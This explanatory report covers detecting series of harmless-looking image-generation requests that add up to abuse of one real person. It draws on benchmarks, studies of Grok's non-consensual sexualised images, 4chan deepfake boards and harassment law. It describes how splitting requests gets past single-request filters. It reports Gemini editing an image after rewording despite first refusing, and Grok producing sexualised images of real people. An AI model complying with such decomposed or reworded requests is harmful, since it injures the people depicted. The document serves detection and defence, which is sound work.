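# Detecting when a series of harmless-looking image requests adds up to abuse of one person

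## The problem and the terms it needs

An image generator makes or alters pictures from written instructions. Most current systems also accept an uploaded photograph, so anyone who has a picture of a real person can change it by describing the change. The companies that run these systems forbid many uses, including non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexualised pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) studies such imagery on the social network X. The companies enforce their rules with automatic checks, most of which judge one request or one picture at a time. A user who wants to sexualise, smear or harass someone can therefore get the result through a series of requests that are each acceptable alone. The detection problem is to recognise when such a series amounts to abuse.

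### The Dana case and its innocent twin

Suppose a user uploads a photo of Dana, a teacher. Over five turns, the user asks an image generator to put a glass in her hand, lay her head on a desk, add a dented car behind her, place some pupils in the room, and print a date stamp on the picture. Each edit is ordinary, and no request mentions alcohol. Yet the fifth picture looks like a dated record of a teacher drinking at work in front of children, perhaps after a crash on the way in, though none of this happened. If the user sends the picture to the school, Dana may lose her job.

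A *series* is the ordered requests and the images returned, whether the requests come from one user or several people acting together. The *target* is the real, identifiable person the images depict, in this case Dana. *Decomposition* is splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look acceptable alone.

Now suppose a health charity is making a leaflet about alcohol at work, and Dana has agreed to appear in it. The designer uploads the same photo, types the same five requests, and gets the same picture. This series is innocent because of Dana's agreement and where the picture goes next, but neither can be seen in the prompts or the picture.

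Reviewers for *Seeing the Edit* (2026), a work on detecting edits made by written instruction, faced the same limit. They picked one plausible purpose for each edit, such as improving a picture's look, protecting privacy or spreading misinformation, under guidelines to judge a possible use of the edit rather than the creator's actual motivation. They also rated potential harm from 0 to 3, assuming that people believe the picture is real. A 2 means a potentially substantive effect on judgements about a person, event or record. The smear of Dana and the leaflet picture would get the same score, plausibly at least 2.

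A detector that receives only the five prompts and the pictures gets identical input in both cases, so it will either miss the smear or wrongly flag the designer. To tell the cases apart, it needs information from outside the series, such as proof of consent or a complaint from Dana. Most real cases will be easier than this pair because the series will match less closely and an abusive user often reveals some sign of intent.

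### Three forms of series

The five requests about Dana are an example of *stepwise editing*: the user changes one picture step by step until it is abusive. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this in a benchmark, a standard set of test cases for comparing systems. A first prompt produces an image, and three further instructions each edit the previous result, with every request innocuous by itself. The share of harmful results was 31.3% for GPT-5 and 53.9% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 26.4% and 44.0% when a single text prompt aimed at the same outcomes. Splitting the request therefore raised the share by about five to ten percentage points in these 2025 models. The test covered general categories of harm, such as violence and sexual content, but not smears of a particular person.

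A check on finished pictures could in principle catch the abusive image that stepwise editing produces, but how well it works depends on the kind of abuse. If the series ends in a sexualised picture of the target, an image classifier can look for the sexual content. The last picture of Dana contains no nudity, blood or slur, and harms her through what it makes people believe.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of risk functional visual harm in *FVH-Bench*, which tests five types, including fabricated evidence. They ran existing safety detectors on 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same formats. The dedicated detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful images. General-purpose models did better when they checked separately for relevant content, real harm and visual support for that harm, catching 80.4% or 90.8%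 depending on the model, with no false alarms on the harmless images. The higher detection rates are encouraging for stepwise editing because they suggest that an output check can learn to recognise a fabricated record. The lack of false alarms carries over less well to the leaflet case, because the same picture can be used for the leaflet or the smear, whereas the harmless images in the test were different from the harmful ones.

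In a *harmful set*, the user asks for several pictures that are each acceptable alone but abusive when seen together. One picture might show Dana at a shop counter with a bottle, another Dana asleep at a desk, and a third Dana beside a dented car outside the school. Posted in that order, they falsely suggest that Dana has a drinking problem, though no single picture does. Even a very good check will miss this if it examines the finished pictures one by one instead of as a set. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies this form of abuse using picture stories of two to five panels that demean a social group. It explicitly distinguishes them from the stepwise editing studied in earlier work, where the attacker still wants a single image that is itself unsafe.

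A user can also spread a series of either form over several sessions, accounts or services, which changes who holds the evidence. (A *session* is one continuous conversation with an image generator, including the uploaded and generated pictures.) If the user makes the first three edits of Dana's photo on one service and the last two on another, the second service still produces the abusive final image and could detect it, though it receives the earlier work only as an uploaded photograph with no history. A harmful set made with one picture per account gives a detector the least evidence of any combination, because no account contains anything abusive and there is no abusive final image.

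The best measurements of how spreading an attack across accounts affects detection come from text. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) split hacking tasks among AI agents in separate contexts, which stood in for separate user accounts. A monitor that read one context at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks, at settings where it caught nearly every attack that stayed inside one context. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which uses text questions, similarly concludes that detection across separate contexts needs some memory that joins them. This reasoning does not depend on the medium, but the 20% figure may be different for images, which neither paper covers.

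### What the generator keeps, and where the checks sit

Older image generators handled each prompt independently. Leng and colleagues describe newer conversational ones that carry earlier instructions, generated images and sometimes the user's uploads from turn to turn, so a user can type a short instruction and get the same person in the same room with one thing changed. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, developers can include the earlier images or their identifiers in a new request, or point to the previous response. Google's *Thought signatures* page tells developers to send back the signatures from the model's earlier responses so that its image model keeps the full context.

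In a session like this, the provider's system already has the earlier steps when the fifth request about Dana arrives, and its designers choose whether any check reads them. But OpenAI also offers a simpler interface that edits a picture from one prompt, outside any conversation. A user can build the whole series there without a session by uploading each result for the next edit.

An image request can be checked at several points. The model itself may decline, which Lee and colleagues call a model-level refusal. In a system-level refusal, software around the model blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. On their image tasks, all refusals from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were system-level.

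A prompt filter checks the text before generation starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes using a language model for these policy checks. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for version 2.6.) Image filters check the uploads and the finished picture. In OpenAI's system, one safety model trained to reason about both text and images checks both, and the company also analyses uploads and prompts together to find malicious edits.

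An image filter may still give the picture little weight. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine instructions each and sent them to deployed editing systems. Google's and OpenAI's systems blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of the requests whose wording showed harmful intent. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a change of brightness, they blocked 24.2% and 22.4%. Yang and colleagues grant that it is debatable whether a system should refuse a neutral edit of an unsafe picture, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. The results still suggest that filters could miss abuse built up over several edits, because a request for a date stamp is neutral in wording and by that turn almost everything incriminating is in the picture.

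A *single-request filter* checks only the current prompt or image. A *session monitor* is a separate model that reads the accumulated session and judges it as a whole. A *user-level monitor* keeps a record of one account across sessions.

Account review comes last and usually happens after the fact. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists warnings, blocked responses and, rarely, bans, and says trained staff help review reports from the public. Google uses automated systems and human review to look for, among other things, the use of someone's image without consent, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini developer interface for 55 days to make such review possible, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page.

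It is less clear how far account review links requests about one target. For biological misuse, the OpenAI card describes reviewing whole conversations and suspending accounts when misuse is ongoing, but for other harms it mentions broader monitoring without giving details. The developer guide recommends, but does not require, that apps other companies build on OpenAI's models attach a stable, disguised identifier for each end user. Without one, a series of requests made through such an app may reach OpenAI mixed in with those of the app's other customers.

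Public test results also assess prompts one at a time. For one of the two 2.5 models, OpenAI reports that 1.64% of its adversarial prompts got a forbidden image past every check in a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. OpenAI wrote each of those prompts to produce a forbidden image, so the figure does not cover a series in which no single prompt would produce one.

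### Measuring a detector

Five measures recur in this field, and four of them are calculated directly from counts. Leng and colleagues tested a session monitor on the prompts of 110 hateful and 110 harmless picture stories. The middle column below shows the counts implied by their published rates, with hateful stories labelled "abusive". The right-hand column applies the same rates to hypothetical traffic in which one series in a thousand is abusive.

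| | Test by Leng and colleagues | Invented traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive series flagged | 107 | 107 |
| Abusive series missed | 3 | 3 |
| Innocent series flagged | 2 | 1,998 |
| Innocent series passed | 108 | 107,892 |
| Base rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| False-positive rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 98.2% | 5.1% |

*Recall* is the share of abusive series that the detector flags, here 107 of 110. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent series that it flags, here 2 of 110. *Precision* is the share of flagged series that are abusive, here 107 of 109. The paper prints 97.7% for precision, which does not match its other figures. The *base rate* is the share of all series that are abusive.

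Precision depends heavily on the base rate, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. In the right-hand column, the detector has the same recall and false-positive rate as before, but about 19 of every 20 people it flags have done nothing wrong. A precision figure is therefore almost meaningless without the base rate. The base rate of one in a thousand is only an illustration, and the real share could be higher or far lower.

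The fifth measure, *AUC* ("area under the curve"), applies to detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose three abusive series score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two innocent ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The abusive series scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen the score at which to raise an alarm, but it does not measure how many false alarms an operator should expect.

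All five numbers depend on which innocent cases go into the test. On a test made only of pairs like Dana's, a detector limited to prompts and pictures would score an AUC of 0.5 whatever its design, because both members of each pair get the same score. Leng and colleagues matched their pairs closely, but each pair differs somewhere in the text, which gave the monitor a difference it could use. In one pair, a hunter's last remark demeans three children, while in the harmless version a park ranger replaces him and comments on the weather for a hike. The stories also had to target a group or vulnerable population, and the selection rules excluded stories about only a specific individual. No published test appears to measure a detector on series against one real person, so 97.3% recall at a 1.8% false-positive rate is a result for a related and probably easier problem.

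## What recorded cases show

People have used image generators to sexualise real individuals on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this and other criminal uses of AI-generated content as well documented, but says that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Existing counts show a fair amount about who sexualises real people and whom they target, but much less about series in which every request looks innocent, because researchers found their cases by looking for sexual requests or sexual pictures.

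Most of the data concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which has its own account on X. A user can reply to someone's photo, tag the account and describe a change, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a paper by three Delft University of Technology researchers, contrasts this with the older method, in which an abuser had to find a tool, obtain a photo, make the picture in private and then post it elsewhere. On X, one public exchange replaces all four steps. This makes the abuse easier, but it also lets outsiders read the requests, which they cannot do when someone uses a generator in a private chat.

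### The wave of December 2025 and January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

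The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images containing women, the other classified those images as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand. The reporters estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million images, were sexualised, and they call this figure conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an organisation that researches online hate, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. It also found 101 that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints these counts.

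A random sample of 20,000 has a sampling error of less than one percentage point on a figure like 65%, so chance does not explain the gap between the two estimates. The definitions explain at least part of it, because the Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

Neither figure is a count of abuse. As The Independent notes, the Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts. It therefore could not tell how many pictures were edits, whether the original was already sexualised, whether the person had agreed, or how many requests went into making each picture.

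A much smaller sample shows more about how people worked. The Guardian described about 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, nearly three quarters of them requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Users coached one another on prompts and suggested further changes to pictures that Grok had already made. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points to similar coordination away from X, in Telegram groups that help people make such images with Grok. The risk of several people creating a series together is therefore real, although nobody has counted how often it happens.

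Around 8 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, which continued to produce sexual content in private.

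The new limits also failed against undisguised requests. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine of the agency's reporters. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised imagery for 45 of 55 prompts, and in 31 of those 45 the reporters had said the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it did so for 29 of 43 prompts, even when the reporters said the subject had not consented. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

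A single-request filter could have stopped many of these Grok cases, since the prompt stated the abuse. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The cases are limited evidence about series, because a user who can get the picture by asking for it has no reason to split the request into harmless-looking steps. A service with stricter filters may well see a larger share of disguised series than Grok did.

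In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok's platform. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had made no finding against X by mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

### The Delft count

The Delft researchers collected their data after X had introduced its restrictions. They asked X for access under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X declined. They then set up ten accounts and used them to visit Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026, saving roughly the twenty most recent conversations each time. They collected 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 contained a picture made by Grok. The pictures in 1,436 of these were no longer available, which left 50,041 conversations to analyse.

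The team used Qwen3.5, an openly available model that reads both text and images, to check every conversation for whether the user explicitly asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and whether Grok complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One person then reviewed all of those and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041, rejecting about 42% of what the model had flagged. Having a single reviewer is a weakness, which the team accepted to expose fewer people to disturbing material.

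The true share may be somewhat higher. The team tested the model on 200 conversations that three of them had labelled independently, and it caught more than 98% of the cases. But only 100 of the 200 conversations came from the 47,398 in the full data that the model had passed as harmless. If just 1% of those 47,398 were missed cases, there would be about 470 more, and the share would be close to 4%.

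The 3% count and the January estimates of 41% and 65% measure different things, as the table shows, so the gap between them does not necessarily show a steep fall. The table also includes a fourth count, which Bouchaud made for the nonprofit AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

| Source | Period | Material | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
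| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% |

The first three counts could include invented people and users who asked for pictures of themselves in swimwear, while the Delft count required an explicit request about a real person. The total number of images fell after X restricted the feature to paying users, but the Delft team has no comparable sample from before the restrictions and says it cannot tell whether abuse became more or less common. It did find that abuse continued throughout the five weeks, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's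 conversations and once in slightly more than 6%.

The 3.05% rate is about thirty times the base rate of one in a thousand invented earlier to illustrate precision. But it comes from open requests on a lightly guarded service and is not an estimate for series that hide their purpose.

### Several kinds of edit, but how many steps?

The Delft team used language models to sort the 1,526 cases into eleven overlapping kinds of edit. The most common exposed more of the body (60.4%), put the person in a sexualised outfit (54.1%) or removed clothing (42.2%). About a quarter of cases added props, effects or another person, and a fifth changed the pose or viewing angle. Less common edits altered the material of the clothes or the shape of the body or face. Only 5.2% of cases replaced clothes with swimwear, the edit X singled out in January. Because the study counted only requests that Grok fulfilled,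 the low figure may partly reflect X's new block, with other revealing outfits still getting through.

Three quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of edit. The researchers conclude that much of the abuse works through incremental changes, many of which could look harmless on their own, but the published numbers support a weaker claim. If the researchers are right, these cases would be the best real-world data on stepwise editing.

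The average case matched 2.94 kinds of edit, but a user could reach that number in one message because the kinds overlap. For example, a single request to swap someone's clothes for a particular revealing costume can count as more exposure, a sexualised outfit and a costume swap. The conversations were also short, averaging just under three posts across the whole collection, typically an earlier post for context, the user's request and Grok's reply. The paper reports that 21% of cases had "only one user request", but from the context this appears to mean one kind of edit, and the paper gives no count of turns.

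Some of the cases were clearly steps in a longer series. In one example the researchers summarise, a user was unhappy with an earlier result and asked Grok to change the pose. In another, a user referred to a costume from a previous request. Nobody has measured how often this stepwise editing occurs in these data.

The selection rule is a more basic limit, because it required an explicit request for sexualised imagery at both the model and human review stages. A series like the one about Dana, in which no request mentions the goal, would be excluded even if it ended in a sexualised picture. The study therefore cannot show how common wholly innocent-looking series are.

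The words of a request can be a poor guide to its effect, as with the request for a date stamp on Dana's picture. In many of the costume swaps, the user gave Grok a picture of the target and a picture of the clothing and asked it to combine them, so the text alone may reveal little.

### Who the targets are, and who comes back

The user targeted one person in 85.9% of the confirmed cases and two people in another 11.6%. This is encouraging for detectors that follow a target through a session, since there is usually only one to follow. The figures count people within each conversation, so they don't show whether users kept returning to the same person across conversations. The model labelled 80.9% of the targets as feminine-presenting.

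Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, close to the shares for celebrities and content creators, but this estimate is unreliable. In a check, the model assigned the right public role to only 52% of targets, and the human annotators often disagreed with each other too. The researchers call the share conservative because some private people probably ended up in other categories, but some little-known content creators could also have been labelled as private. Private people still seem to be a substantial minority, so a filter for famous faces would leave many targets unprotected.

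The abuse was concentrated among a small number of users. Of 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 had at least one confirmed case. Of those, 170 (20.3%) had more than one, and they accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2% of the total. The nine most active users accounted for 309, an average of 34 each. The real concentration is probably higher, because the team saw only a sample of Grok's traffic and some users with one recorded case will have had others outside the sample.

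If X had blocked every account immediately after its first confirmed case, the 839 first cases would still have happened, but the other 687, or 45% of the total, would not. This is a rough estimate of what a user-level monitor could achieve, and the actual benefit in this sample would have been smaller because it assumes perfect detection and that no blocked user opened a new account. Even so, it is a strong argument for keeping a record of each account's past activity.

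This evidence gives weaker support for remembering whom an account has targeted. The researchers recommend ways to identify repeated targeting of one person, but they do not report whether repeat requesters stayed with the same target. The nine most active users could each have pursued one woman for five weeks, which would be a series about a single target, or they could have requested images of dozens of celebrities. The case counts would be the same either way.

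The researchers could not contact the people in the pictures to ask about consent, so they relied on the users' wording. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person shown, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to someone else. Leaving out the 57 lowers the overall share from 3.05% to 2.94%. Consent remains uncertain in both groups, because a person can agree to a friend's edit and an abuser can pretend to be the target.

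The annotators' agreement on the 200 test conversations was substantial, at 0.73 and 0.74 for the two questions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They still disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and the edit showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate. Missing images and short context made these judgements harder. A session monitor would have more context, but it would still need a rule for borderline pictures.

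### Abuse made with tools that no provider watches

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post a photo of someone and ask other users to make a sexually explicit version. Unlike requests to Grok, most of these requests don't pass through a company that could check them. Over the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026, the researchers identified 15,902 such images, using automated detectors, and 8,203 videos, for a total of 24,105. They included all the successfully processed videos after manually checking 200 and finding that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content.

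Openly available models dominated production. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images and the Wan model for 66.5% of the videos. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer without a safety filter. No provider receives the prompts, so none can monitor the session or keep an account record. The researchers also saw people get around the restrictions of general-purpose services, but only in a few cases.

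This limits what even an excellent detector at a provider can prevent. Someone who wants a sexualised picture of a classmate can split the request into innocent-looking steps on a guarded service, or post one photo on the forum and hope that a stranger responds. Posting requires no skill but is unreliable. The researchers matched only 22.6% of the 16,876 requests to a response, though they think the true rate is probably higher because their face matching missed some. The tools are also hard to remove. Nearly all the explicit customised models shared on the forum were available from a single archive, and 63% of the models in that archive had been deleted from their original host at least once.

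Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the pictures and videos and were the subject of about 75% of the requests. The first figure is a share of items, not of people targeted. The classifier that separated celebrities from others correctly labelled 88 of 100 test images. Cui and colleagues contrast the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift towards ordinary people. Some of that difference must come from the choice of site, because MrDeepFakes, the best-known subject of earlier studies, allowed only celebrity targets.

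How the items are spread across targets matters more for detection. Ten celebrities accounted for 15.7% of all the celebrity material, while each private person appeared in only a few items, which rarely left the thread where they were first posted. A detector that waits for many pictures of the same person would do badly on private targets, because there may be only two or three pictures of each.

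A small group was again responsible for much of the activity. Sixty-one named accounts had each posted at least five items, and together they made 20.7% of the total. The most active account made 780. Because 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, it is unknown how concentrated the rest of the activity was. Unlike the repeat requesters on X, these users mostly make pictures for other people. If one of them used a service with safeguards, the account's history would show many unrelated targets, and the people with a grudge against those targets would never appear in it. Some producers asked requesters for the target's name and their relationship to her, which suggests that many requests were about people the requester knew.

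### Campaigns that are not sexual

There is much less evidence on smears, stalking and bullying at school. All the counts above started from sexual requests or pictures, so they don't measure how common other abuse is. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes Grok pictures that were degrading or violent as well as sexual, including scenes that suggested a physical assault on a real woman. It reports individual pictures without the sequence of requests that led to them.

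Non-sexual abuse is harder to count with the same methods. An image classifier can search half a million pictures for nudity or revealing clothes, but a researcher needs facts from outside the picture to recognise a smear like the one of Dana. Those facts are more likely to come from a complaint, a school's investigation or a court case than from a sample of public posts. Even a complaint may contain only the final picture, and the requests that produced it would then have to come from the provider's logs.

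## Deciding which series count as abuse

The people who train a detector and the people who review its alarms both have to decide whether a series is abusive or innocent, so both need a written rule. Most rules about images apply to one picture at a time, but the Dana case has to be judged as a series. Harassment and stalking law is a better model because it already applies to repeated acts against one person, taken together.

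### Courses of conduct

In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment of another person, if the person responsible knows or ought to know that it does. When there is one victim, the conduct must occur on at least two occasions, but no single act has to be unlawful in itself. Conduct includes speech, and harassment includes causing alarm or distress.

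A person "ought to know" that their conduct amounts to harassment if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. The accused has a defence if they can show that they were trying to prevent or detect crime, that the law authorised or required what they did, or that it was reasonable in the circumstances. The Act's examples of stalking include publishing material that relates, or purports to relate, to a person, which could cover fabricated pictures. But the threshold is fairly high. Case headlines in Personnel Today's *Protection from harassment* give the test as "oppressive and unacceptable" conduct and mention "an element of real seriousness".

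US federal law has a similar offence. Section 2261A of the federal criminal code (govinfo, *Title 18*) applies to someone who uses an online service for a course of conduct intended to harass, intimidate or injure another person. The conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or it must cause, be an attempt to cause or be reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Section 2266 defines a course of conduct as two or more acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose".

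Suppose the user makes all five edits of Dana's photo in one evening and emails the last picture to her school once. The edits cause Dana no distress while she doesn't know about them, and the email is only one occasion. The British Act doesn't specify how far apart two occasions must be, so lawyers could argue about whether the editing and the email count as separate occasions. A second email a month later would remove most of that doubt.

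The American definition fits the editing better. The five edits, to the glass, the desk, the car, the pupils and the date stamp, are separate acts that build one false story, which is good evidence of a continuing purpose. But a prosecutor also has to prove that the user meant to harass, intimidate or injure Dana, and a picture that never leaves the user's laptop is unlikely to distress her. The British Act has a weaker mental requirement, since it is enough that the user ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment.

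A rule for detectors can combine the American unit, acts with a continuing purpose, with the British standard of what someone ought to know. The British standard assumes a reasonable person with the *same information* as the accused. The user who smears Dana knows that the story is false, and the leaflet designer knows that she agreed to the picture, but the provider knows neither. The rule therefore has to use what a reasonable person would expect from the requests, the pictures and anything else the provider has on file, which is a weaker basis than a court would have.

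Section 7 of the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* also treats an act as the conduct of two people if one helps, encourages or gets the other to do it. Someone who persuades two strangers on a forum, a week apart, to each make a degrading picture of the same woman could therefore count as having acted on two occasions without making either picture.

The Act is harder to apply to a stranger who makes one picture each of fifty women. A separate provision on harassing several people requires only one occasion per victim, but it applies only when the harasser aims to pressure someone into doing something or not doing it. The busiest producers on the 4chan board appear to work for many different requesters, so a provider that copied the legal test exactly would miss much of what they do. A provider therefore needs a second rule for accounts used repeatedly to abuse different people.

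### Laws that judge one picture

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a US federal law, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate picture, made or altered by technical means, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell from an authentic one. If the person is an adult, the prosecution must also show four things:

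- The person did not consent to publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The picture does not show a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause it.

The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The picture of Dana could cause all three, but the Act does not cover it because the picture is not intimate. Under the Act, publishing a sexualised forgery or threatening to publish it is the same offence whether the user made it in one request or twenty, and making it is not an offence. That is reasonable for a law about publication, but it gives little guidance to a provider that must decide after ten requests whether to allow another.

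The Act's removal duty has a gap for stepwise editing. A platform must take down a non-consensual intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". A series can leave a dozen versions that are not identical because they differ by one small edit, so the target may have to report each one. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, now takes complaints about those that miss the deadline, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

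The first conviction under the Act shows how the two kinds of law can work together. From December 2024 to June 2025, an Ohio man harassed at least six women with calls, threats and sexual images, some real and some AI-generated, and sent fabricated videos of at least one woman to her co-workers. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and producing obscene material depicting children (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). The stalking charge could cover the whole campaign, including the phone calls, whereas the forgery charge concerned particular published pictures.

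404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that the first man sentenced under the act received 15 years in prison. That sentence covers much more than the forgeries, which carry at most two years when the victim is an adult. The results were openly sexual, so this is not a case of disguised requests. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, so a single provider might have seen only a small part of what he was doing.

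British law can apply before an image is published. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally make a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to request one. These offences still depend on what an image shows, so they would not cover the smear of Dana either.

### Company rules and the hijab test

Company policies, as written, are broader than these laws. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), Google's policy bans non-consensual intimate imagery, harassment, bullying, insults and violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The smear of Dana would break such a rule however many steps it took. OpenAI's policies also prohibit non-consensual intimate content, and its safety tests include fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. X's January statement about Grok was narrower, covering only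 revealing clothing. None of these provisions defines when several acceptable requests add up to a violation.

In practice, the systems may treat fewer edits as abuse than the policies do. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026), published on 1 October 2026, describes a test in which the Guardian asked four assistants to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first refused, saying that it could not alter someone's appearance without consent, but showed the woman without a hijab when asked to make her look more "western". Claude, which cannot edit images, said it would not make the edit anyway. ChatGPT and Grok did, however, refuse to remove a woman's dress.

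ChatGPT's explanation was that a hijab covers only the head, whereas removing a dress would reveal the body. It later acknowledged that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can violate her privacy or religious practice. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the actual rule, but this one fits the edits, which also included removing a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. SmarterArticles concludes that the systems allow or refuse such edits according to whether they expose skin. This is plausible, although the test involved only a few requests and the woman in the hijab was not a real person.

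Gemini's answers are the most relevant to series. It first refused the edit, citing lack of consent, then made it when only the wording of the request had changed. A check that compared the two requests could have identified the second as another attempt at the same result.

The harm in such edits depends on who the picture shows. Changing a hat is trivial for most people, but removing a hijab may humiliate a woman who wears one for religious reasons. Adding one can also be abusive. According to SmarterArticles, WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from early January and found that in about 5% of them, users had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or made her wear it. A rule that listed forbidden garments would miss edits that remove clothing, and would also flag legitimate requests from costume designers.

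Sometimes the same harm occurs without an abusive user. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter in Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services, 22 of which replaced the hijab with invented hair. Tech Times UK's *I Don't Know Who That Person Is* (2026) describes a woman whose workplace photo lost the visible signs of her rare skin condition after an AI edit. These are serious faults in the tools, but a detector should not flag a user who asked only for a neater portrait. A series counts as abuse only if the harmful effect follows from what the user asked for or chose to keep building on.

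### Consent and self-depiction

The Take It Down Act defines consent as affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, free from force, fraud or coercion. It also specifies that consent to the creation of an intimate picture does not establish consent to its publication. The same distinction is useful for pictures that are not intimate. Dana's agreement to appear in a leaflet about alcohol would not cover someone sending the picture to her school as a genuine photograph.

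A provider can rarely verify consent, though it may see signs of it. The designer could upload a signed release or work from the charity's account. These signs are not proof, since an abuser could forge a release. The absence of any sign is even weaker evidence that consent is missing, because hardly anyone gets written permission before adding a party hat to a friend's photo. Missing consent should count only when the pictures would also cause serious harm, because otherwise most joke edits would break the rule.

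Self-depiction raises the same problem. The Act exempts people who publish sexual forgeries of themselves, and providers have good reason to let adults edit their own photos freely. But anyone can type "this is me", and some users in the Delft data did.

How far a provider trusts a user's claim to be the person pictured should depend on how much harm a false claim would do. If the user wants a tidier background, a false claim does little harm, and the provider can accept it. If the result would be sexualised or degrading, a false claim could do serious harm, so the provider needs better evidence than a sentence in the chat. A live selfie would be stronger evidence, but it would require honest users to hand over a scan of their face.

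### Satire, news and evidence

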